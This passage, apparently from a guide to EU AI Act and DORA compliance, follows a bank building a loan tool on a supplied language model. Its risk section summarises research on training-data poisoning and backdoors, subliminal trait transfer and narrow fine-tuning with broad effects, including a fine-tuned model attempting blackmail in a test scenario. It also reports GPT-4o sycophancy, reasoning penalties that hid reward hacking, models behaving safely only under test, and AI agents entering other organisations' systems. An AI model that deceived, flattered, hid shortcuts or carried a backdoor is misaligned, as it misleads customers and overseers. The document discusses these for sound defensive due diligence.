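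The phrase "strict subset" is accurate about training data but slightly too strong overall, because Annex XII contains a few practical items that Annex XI lacks, such as the versions of relevant software. A bigger limitation is that the paper analyses legal texts and works through a simplified example, but does not examine the documentation providers send, which could be better or worse than the legal minimum.

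Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that technical work on the Act, including an earlier version of their own, has wrongly assumed that companies must document every item in a model's training data. According to them, Article 11 requires only a general description of training data, and the provider of the underlying model owes a summary. A company that builds on the model can rely on that summary, but it must document the parts it controls, such as fine-tuning data and any documents the system searches when it answers.

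Paul and Nandy use the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness to show why those parts deserve attention. When its owner rebuilds the document collection, the rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%, although the model's weights are unchanged. In the loan tool, the equivalent parts are the bank's instructions and its code for handling scans. A bank would have its priorities wrong if it spent months asking for details of the training data but kept no record of changes to its own instructions.

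Paul and Nandy have the better reading of what the Act requires. Article 53 doesn't give the bank a right to the training data, and no rule makes the bank document a collection of billions of web pages. But this doesn't solve the problem that Punzi and colleagues describe. The automated check that Paul and Nandy propose for the provider's summary confirms only that the summary exists and that a computer can read it, so a summary could pass without helping the bank decide whether the model reads payslips correctly.

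The dispute also puts too much weight on the training data. Even the full Annex XI file would probably not explain why a model misreads one payslip layout, because the file describes the data in general terms. The bank would gain more from the provider's evaluation results and a description of what changed between versions, both of which a provider could share without revealing its training data. Gardhouse and colleagues write that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is built into a particular system. They are writing about AI agents, but the point also applies to the loan tool. The bank would therefore have to run its own tests even if it had the whole file.

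### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

For high-risk systems, the Act requires a contract that could provide some of this. Article 25(4), as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text), requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so the parties need not argue about whether a model is a "component".

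Article 25(4) does not list what the agreement must contain, but the bank could ask for the three things required by the amended Article 25(2). That provision applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk, so before building anything, the bank should check whether the supplier's terms rule out credit decisions.

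The written agreement has several limits:

- It is mandatory only for high-risk systems, and whether the loan tool is one is debatable.
- The duty starts only when the postponed high-risk rules do, on 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.
- It covers what the bank needs for the AI Act. Information that the bank needs only for DORA has to come from the ordinary contract.
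- Where a cloud platform stands between the bank and the model provider, the text does not settle which of them must sign.

The amendment also makes breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. That gives a reluctant supplier a reason to negotiate. But the duty to have an agreement falls on both parties, so a bank that put a high-risk tool into service without one could also be fined.

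The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. Guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain are also still in preparation, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. Until the terms and guidelines are published, each bank has to negotiate its own terms, usually with a much larger company.

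### Enforcement so far

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to special rules in Article 111(3) for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to it. A bank that stays on an older pinned version for stability may have to wait longest for that version's documentation.

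The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received them, but dates them to 1 September. The Commission confirmed the requests that day, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Spanish site describes two groups of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. It says the second group went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary.

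The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, says they followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents got into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

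These accounts describe questions rather than fines, and none mentions the documentation owed to downstream providers. The public summaries may improve first, since the AI Office has already asked about missing ones. Enforcement meant to protect a bank could also take away the model it uses. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman as saying on 11 September that, in extreme cases, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

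If a provider ignores the bank's request for documentation, the bank can complain under Article 89(2). In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers and to give enough information for it to assess the alleged breach. Dated copies of the unanswered requests would be the obvious evidence. The bank cannot complain anonymously, although the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially. The Commission sets no deadline for a decision, so the bank cannot count on getting the documents through a complaint before it has to approve a new version.

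A firm that is only a deployer has no such channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is for other breaches of the Act and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. If the writing assistant's vendor cannot get proper documentation from the model provider, the bank can press the vendor to complain. The bank has more leverage if the contract already obliges the vendor to obtain the documents.

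## When retraining or fine-tuning shifts legal responsibility

After a provider retrains its model, the bank needs to know whether the law treats the result as a new model or a later version of the old one, because that determines which documents the provider owes. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become a provider itself.

### The provider's retraining

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the main training run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by or on behalf of the provider belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), says such development never creates a new model.

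| Change | Legal result on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| The provider carries out a new large pre-training run | A new model |
| The provider trains the existing model further, fine-tunes it or quantizes it | The same model |
| The provider edits the system prompt, a filter or the serving software | The same model |
| The bank or the cloud platform changes the weights | The same model, unless the change is big enough to make that company the provider of a modified model |

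The guidelines don't bind anyone, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

A customer can't tell from product names or version numbers whether two releases are legally the same model. GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.6 could be one model in law or several, depending on how many large pre-training runs OpenAI carried out.

The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, so after retraining it can revise the existing Annex XII documents rather than write new ones. The revised documents may describe only the current release and omit the one the bank still uses, so the bank should ask which dated releases each document covers.

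The lifecycle rule also affects which releases get the later compliance deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025. A newer release could still qualify if the provider developed it from one of those models, so GPT-5's release date alone is not enough to determine which deadline applies.

When an update makes the model confuse gross and net pay, the bank's tool behaves differently, but in law the bank is still using the same model from the same provider. If the contract requires notice only of a "new model", the provider may not have to tell the bank about the update. The bank should tie its approvals, tests and contract terms to dated versions of the model.

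The Commission's approach makes sense for setting providers' duties. A provider stays responsible for the model as it develops and doesn't have to redo its paperwork after every small adjustment. But a customer can't use the rule to determine whether last month's tests are still valid.

### The bank's own fine-tuning

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original, measured in floating-point operations (basic calculations).

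For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

(5 × 10²⁵) / 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Now suppose the bank fine-tunes that model on 20,000 loan documents of 2,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. The model processes 120 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token. If the model has 500 billion parameters and uses them all for every token, the fine-tuning takes

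6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The run would have to be about 46,000 times larger to reach the threshold. If the bank trained on each document once, it would need about 2.8 billion loan documents.

Providers often keep the original model's training compute secret. If the bank cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the 10²⁵ floating-point operations above which the Act presumes such risk. For other models, it is a third of the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as indicative of a GPAI model.

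| What the bank knows | Threshold (operations) | The bank's run as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.002% |
| Original compute unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.01% |
| Original compute unknown, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 1% |

The fallback is five times stricter than the true threshold for this model, but the bank is far below both. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, and acknowledges that the amount of computing is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A small fine-tuning run can make a tool much worse at reading payslips while staying far below the threshold.

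If the bank did cross that threshold, its documentation duties would cover only the modification, including the new training data. But if the model posed systemic risk, the bank would also have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points to an exemption in recital 97 for models used purely internally. It does not apply where the model affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others, so a lender could hardly rely on it for a loan tool.

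Many banks fine-tune through an API. They upload examples, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. In that case, the provider may legally count as the one modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case and treats control over the weights as an important factor.

None of this settles who the provider of the AI *system* is. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, such as the interface. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while new instructions change only the system.

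The distinction can decide who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts they had added had elicited the material. A bank whose own instructions led a model to add overtime to basic pay would be in a similar position, even if it had never fine-tuned anything.

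### Is the loan tool high-risk?

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* to explain the categories. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, the draft classifies systems mainly by the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A system with several purposes is high-risk if any one of them is.

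The bank's best argument is Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for an assessment. Recital 53 of the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. Reading net income off a payslip fits that description well.

But the model's figures go straight into the affordability ratio. If the bank describes its system as "document extraction and affordability assessment", the system evaluates creditworthiness, and the exemption becomes hard to defend. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that one reason a system may qualify for the exemption is that it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, but an income figure that turns a rejection into an approval does materially influence the outcome.

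The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement such as the loan officer's does not change a system's classification. The Article 6(3) exemption also does not apply to any system that profiles people. Data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. Having the model copy a figure is probably not profiling, but asking it whether the applicant spends responsibly would be.

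The exemption is therefore plausible if the tool returns only figures, shows the officer where each came from, and leaves the assessment to a separate process. The case for it is weak if the officer sees only the ratio. The bank must also keep its filings consistent. It has recorded in its DORA register that wrong figures could put it in breach of its lending duties, so it would have difficulty telling the same supervisor that the figures barely matter.

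A bank that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for this assessment and, as Schnurr explains, can require corrective measures if they disagree with it.

### When an update becomes a substantial modification

If the tool is high-risk, the bank, as the system's provider, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For credit systems, the provider does this internally, without an outside certifier. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

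Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so an upstream update that makes a bank's tool misread payslips can qualify even if the bank has not changed any code.

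Schnurr discusses a closely similar case, in which a vendor replaces the GPAI model inside a recruitment system and the system's accuracy changes significantly. He concludes that the result depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a change, and he favours leaving routine updates outside the regime. The think tank CERRE published his paper in June 2026, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. At that time, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

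Article 43(4) also says that changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Most supplied models don't learn while in use, so the bank may not be able to rely on this rule when a provider releases a new version. The bank has a better argument under Article 3(23), which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

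"We expect the provider to update the model" would be too vague to count as a plan. The bank could instead write that it will move to later versions if the tool reads net income correctly on at least 99.5% of test payslips overall, and on at least 98% for every common layout. Suppose a new version scores 99.9% on most payslips but 94% on a layout that makes up 5% of them. The overall score is

(0.95 × 99.9%) + (0.05 × 94%) ≈ 99.6%.

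The new version passes the overall test but fails the layout test, so it is outside the plan. If the bank has pinned its current version, it can reject the new one and keep using the pinned one. If it uses an alias instead, it might already be running a substantially modified system, without a new assessment, by the time it sees the test result.

Small changes can also add up. If three updates each reduce accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, the bank might accept each one and end up with a model 0.9 points less accurate than the one it first assessed. Schnurr suggests that authorities might require periodic checks for such cumulative change, though he notes the extra burden. The bank can run these checks itself by comparing every version with the original results as well as with the previous version.

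An update can also cause problems in other systems that use the model's output. In Schnurr's hospital example, the maker of a system that scores surgical risk releases a planned update that makes it more accurate. Two other systems use those scores and may now perform worse because their makers validated them on the old scores. A bank that feeds extracted income figures into a separate credit-scoring model should therefore test the extraction and credit-scoring models together.

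### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), another company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The bank is already the provider of the loan tool because it built the tool for its own use. Article 25(1) matters more for systems the bank buys. If the bank retrains a vendor's credit-scoring system on its own loan files in a way the vendor's assessment didn't cover, it could become the provider of that system and have to carry out a new assessment.

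The more natural reading of Article 25(1) is that the bank remains responsible for its credit system when an upstream model provider releases an update, because the bank chose the model and decided whether to use an alias. The article covers any "third-party" that makes a substantial modification, so the upstream company could arguably become the provider of the credit system by releasing the update. That would have strange results, however, since one update could make the company responsible for thousands of systems it had never seen.

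An AI system's purpose can change without any technical change. Schnurr gives the example of staff who use a general office assistant to compare job candidates, and finds it unclear whether this makes their employer a provider. Loan officers might likewise paste two applicants' bank statements into the assistant that drafts their emails and ask which applicant is more likely to repay. The bank should prohibit this in its rules for staff and, where possible, block it.

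A bank that uses a vendor's high-risk system unchanged is only a deployer, but Article 26 still requires it to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authority and suspend use. A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. It therefore does not need a second monitoring framework, but its existing one still has to detect changes in the model.

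### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets two dates for the high-risk rules:

| Type of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A bank's system already in service by then loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the same analysis applies.

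The exemption may not last long for a tool built on a supplied model. A bank could put the loan tool into service in autumn 2027 with a pinned version of the model, and the provider could retire that version the following spring. The replacement might end the exemption, and the bank would then need a full conformity assessment while it was testing a new model. Preparing the assessment before the deadline would be safer, even if the exemption applies at first.

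### A comparison with medical devices

US medical device law has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

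As Vecchione sets out in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer that trains its own model can fill in all of this. A bank that buys one cannot:

| Part of the plan | Manufacturer that trains its own model | Bank that buys a model |
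|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Can specify them, such as retraining on images from a new scanner | Can say that it will adopt later versions, but not what will be different about them |
| Method of development | Can specify the data and the training procedure | Depends on what the provider discloses |
| Method of validation and implementation | Can specify tests, limits and a staged release | Can do the same for its own tool, if it controls when to switch |
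| Impact assessment | Can assess each planned modification | Can assess the effects of possible errors, and the actual change only after testing |

The bank can still base a useful plan on results, as in the payslip example. The plan would set out which errors the bank will tolerate, who approves a new version, and when to return to the old one. The bank also needs the supplier to provide a pinned version and enough notice to complete the tests.

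The bank's plan would also give it less legal certainty than a device manufacturer has. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas a bank assesses its own credit system under the AI Act. The bank's supervisor could decide two years later that the plan was too broad and that an update the bank treated as routine had needed a new assessment.

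## Assessing the risk of training data the firm cannot see

Before signing, the bank must carry out the risk assessment and supplier checks that Article 28(4) of DORA requires. If it follows BaFin's advice to include retraining, it must also assess future changes to a model whose training data it will never see.

BaFin also suggests assessing the application's importance, the sensitivity of its data and its technical requirements. Firms should consider whether someone could tamper with training data on outside servers. For a critical or important function, Article 28(5) also requires the bank to consider whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality information security standards. Those standards protect the supplier's computers, but a supplier with excellent security can still collect a harmful web page and train on it.

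### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting material in the training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text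 otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The researchers planted the documents themselves, so their result doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model. The models they tested were probably much smaller than the one the bank would buy. Gibberish would do little damage in the loan tool, because the bank's software would reject anything other than three numbers. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

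Later training does not always help. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on data that was 0.1% poison, about 600 times the share for Souly's largest models. In one test, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the attacker's output in 1.1% of attempts after pre-training and in 12.5% after three further stages of training. The effect varied widely, with an interval from 1.9% to 22.4% around the final figure. The models never produced the attacker's output on a standard set of prompts without the trigger.

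The bank doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor, so it could test 10,000 ordinary payslips without finding one. It is better off limiting the harm a bad answer can cause.

Poisoned data can also influence a model without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on data with planted public comments that favoured one name over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the heaviest dose raised the preference for the favoured name from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, but less than 15% survived in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A tool that recommends insurers to customers would be more exposed to this kind of bias than one that copies net pay from a payslip.

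### Traits that pass from one model to another

Providers often train models on text that other models have written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can carry a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers cats.

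The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open-weight models and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in its training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

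A bank has little reason to fear that random numbers have corrupted its supplied model. The finding matters more if the bank fine-tunes a model itself, since LoRA is a common way to do so. If the bank uses another model to write 20,000 training answers, it should record which model wrote them and test the fine-tuned model under the same instructions that the live tool uses.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment closer to commercial practice. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, to train an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. If a newer Gemini model had written the answers, the trained model tended to question whether it was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year. This habit did not carry over if the answers came from other companies' models.

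Deleting the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, the obvious remedy, had almost no effect. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with another model's removed the habit. The researchers call the results preliminary and do not know exactly how the habit spreads. They doubt that subliminal learning is the cause, because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

Applicants upload documents from 2026 to the loan tool every day, so a model that treated recent dates as mistakes could misread or reject valid payslips. If a provider reports that it has filtered out the examples behind a known fault, the bank should ask for test results from the retrained model, because the fault may remain.

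### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

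A provider could truthfully describe both datasets as "programming examples", so a customer could not have spotted the risk from a list of data categories. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often routine updates cause such a change, because it used a high concentration of bad examples, whereas providers normally mix many kinds of data.

Google DeepMind's experiment offers some evidence from a more ordinary mixture. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset, made the trained model more likely to attempt blackmail in an artificial test scenario. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from the same team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages, but warns against assuming the same of other companies' models. The bank should still ask about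 fine-tuning data separately, because a small set can affect a model's behaviour more than its size suggests.

These experiments give the bank good reason to retest the loan tool after an update that supposedly affected only coding or safety. But none of them measured payslip reading, so the bank can't use them to estimate how likely an error is.

### When providers' own checks fall short

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account the following week, the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI thought a new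 training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

OpenAI made this change in a consumer product, so a bank that called a pinned version through the API would not have received it. Flattery is also a bigger danger in a chatbot than in a tool that returns three figures. But the bank can't treat passed tests as evidence about a fault none of them measured.

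In October 2026, Google described a different kind of mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Its safety work on the new model included an analysis of a training run that had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. The penalty was meant to discourage "reward hacking", which is getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

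Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. When training included a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The experiment was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

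According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake with a more important model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of its training episodes. It was at least the company's second such incident.

Suppose the loan tool asks the model to explain where it found each figure. After this kind of training, an answer such as "Net pay, bottom right" could be a poor guide to what the model did, so the bank's software should look for the figure on the page instead. Google's numbers concern shortcuts in training tasks, so they don't show that explanations of payslips are usually false.

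IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote harmful and harmless prompts in different styles. Their models learned to behave safely in tests but unsafely in realistic use, though the researchers had built in the flaw deliberately. The bank can reduce this risk by testing with scans that look like real applications, including the crooked ones.

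### A due-diligence questionnaire

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities issued a joint statement on 31 July 2026 about the risks of the most advanced AI models. *Frontier AI and DORA*, by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the statement places no new legal duties on suppliers. It says they should still expect financial customers to ask more detailed questions about how they govern model development, how they depend on subcontractors and how their models fail. The statement mainly concerns cyber risk, so the bank has to add its own questions about training and accuracy.

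The bank should ask both the cloud platform and the model provider about the dated release it plans to use. Some answers will come from documents that the AI Act entitles the bank to request.

| Question | Realistic answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data sources.** What kinds of data went into pre-training and into fine-tuning? Did other models write any of it? | Broad categories and rough sizes. The provider may confirm that it used synthetic data without naming the model that wrote it. | A public summary and technical documentation that both name this release |
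| **Cut-off dates.** When does the data end at each stage of training? | One published date, with little about later stages | The provider's model page, plus the bank's own test on recent documents |
| **Customer data.** Does either company train on the bank's documents, corrections or feedback ratings? | No, unless the customer agrees, perhaps with an exception for feedback | A contract term that binds both companies, the account settings and the deletion period |
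| **Provenance controls.** How does the provider vet its sources and look for tampering? | A general description of filters and access controls, with no guarantee | An outside audit of the data process, or a trial in which the provider planted bad documents and tried to find them |
| **Release tests.** What did this release get worse at? Who tested it? | Scores for general skills and severe risks, but nothing on payslips | Full results, including failures, and reports by outside testers |
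| **Rollback history.** Which releases has the provider withdrawn or corrected in the past two years? How did it find each fault? | Incidents that are already public | Dated incident reports that give the time to detect the fault and the time to restore the old version |

**Cut-off dates** reveal little about the training data, but the bank can use them to tell which documents are newer than that data. The OpenAI models listed in November 2026 had cut-offs no later than 1 June, so an October payslip was newer than anything they were trained on. It might show a tax rate or a layout that did not exist in May. Almost every document from a new applicant will be too recent in this way, so the bank should test with payslips from the current month.

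The question about **customer data** has to cover feedback. A bank may believe it has barred the provider from training on its documents, while its loan officers press a thumbs-down button and attach the payslip the model misread. Providers can use such ratings in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the contract doesn't say whether feedback counts as customer data, the bank should switch the button off.

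For **provenance controls**, a promise of spot checks is worth very little. In Souly's largest models, the 250 poisoned documents were about one in 620,000, assuming that the clean documents were of similar length. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have had this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/620,000)^10,000 ≈ 1.6%

A trial with planted documents would be better evidence, because it measures how many of them the provider's filters catch. Few providers are likely to share such a result, and the bank shouldn't reject a supplier only because the result is missing.

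Published **release tests** can be extensive without covering what the bank needs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing for several of them. These tests matter to society and are some evidence that the provider takes care, but they don't measure whether the model can distinguish gross from net pay.

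The bank should ask what changed and how the provider measured it, but it shouldn't expect a full explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It describes the current debate as mostly qualitative, so a provider that says it doesn't know why something changed may be telling the truth.

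A provider with an empty **rollback history** may have had no serious faults, or it may not have noticed them. A provider that found a fault through its own monitoring and restored the previous version within a day may be a safer choice than one that reports no incidents and can't explain how it would detect one.

### Scoring the loan tool

The bank can now score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. An impact of 5 means serious harm to many applicants or a serious breach of the law. The scores below are illustrative judgements.

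| Risk | Before controls | What the bank does | After controls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new release returns gross pay as net pay for a common layout | 4 × 4 = 16 | Pins the version, tests each new one and checks the arithmetic on every payslip | 2 × 3 = 6 | Reduce |
| The model misreads documents newer than its training data | 3 × 3 = 9 | Tests with current documents and sends doubtful ones to staff | 2 × 2 = 4 | Reduce |
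| The model gives a false explanation of where it found a figure | 3 × 4 = 12 | Has software find the figure on the page and shows the page to the officer | 3 × 2 = 6 | Reduce |
| The provider or platform changes the model without notice | 3 × 4 = 12 | Requires notice and monitors the answers | 2 × 4 = 8 | Contract away in part |
| Either company trains on applicants' documents | 2 × 5 = 10 | Bans this in the contract and removes names and account numbers | 1 × 4 = 4 | Contract away, and reduce |
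| Text in an uploaded document triggers a backdoor | 1 × 5 = 5 | Accepts only numbers from the model and gives it no access to other systems | 1 × 3 = 3 | Accept what remains |
| Unseen data biases the model's opinion of an applicant | 3 × 5 = 15 | Never asks the model for an opinion | Does not arise | Avoid |

The arithmetic check takes little effort and works whatever the training data contained. The tool asks the model for gross pay, total deductions and net pay, and the software checks that gross pay minus deductions equals net pay. For the applicant who earns €3,400 gross and €2,400 net, deductions are €1,000. If the model returns €3,400 as net pay, the check fails and the payslip goes to a member of staff.

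In the earlier example, this error affected 10 applications a day. If the check caught 90% of them, one a day would get through, which is 30 over 30 working days instead of 300. The check would not catch a Christmas bonus that the model treated as regular income, because the sum would still be correct. The bank needs its own test cases to find that error.

A contract can shift only some of this risk to the supplier. The bank can require notice, ban training on its documents and claim damages for a breach, but it remains responsible to its supervisor and to the applicants. The contract may also cap damages far below the bank's losses.

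The bank can reasonably accept the remaining backdoor risk. To exploit it, someone would have to plant documents in the training data, hope the provider kept them, and then submit the trigger in a loan application. A dishonest applicant would find it much easier to forge a payslip. The reasoning would be different for an AI agent that could make payments, because a successful attack could do much more damage.

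Multiplying likelihood by impact can give a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). The bank could therefore set a limit of 8 for scores after controls, and also have its management review every risk with an impact of 5 before controls.

A supplier's failure to answer should raise the risk score. If the cloud provider won't say whether it trains on customers' documents, the bank might raise the likelihood from 2 to 4. Removing names and account numbers would still reduce the impact to 4, but the score after controls would be 16, twice the limit. The bank would then have to get a written ban on such training or choose another supplier.

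## Writing a change-notification clause

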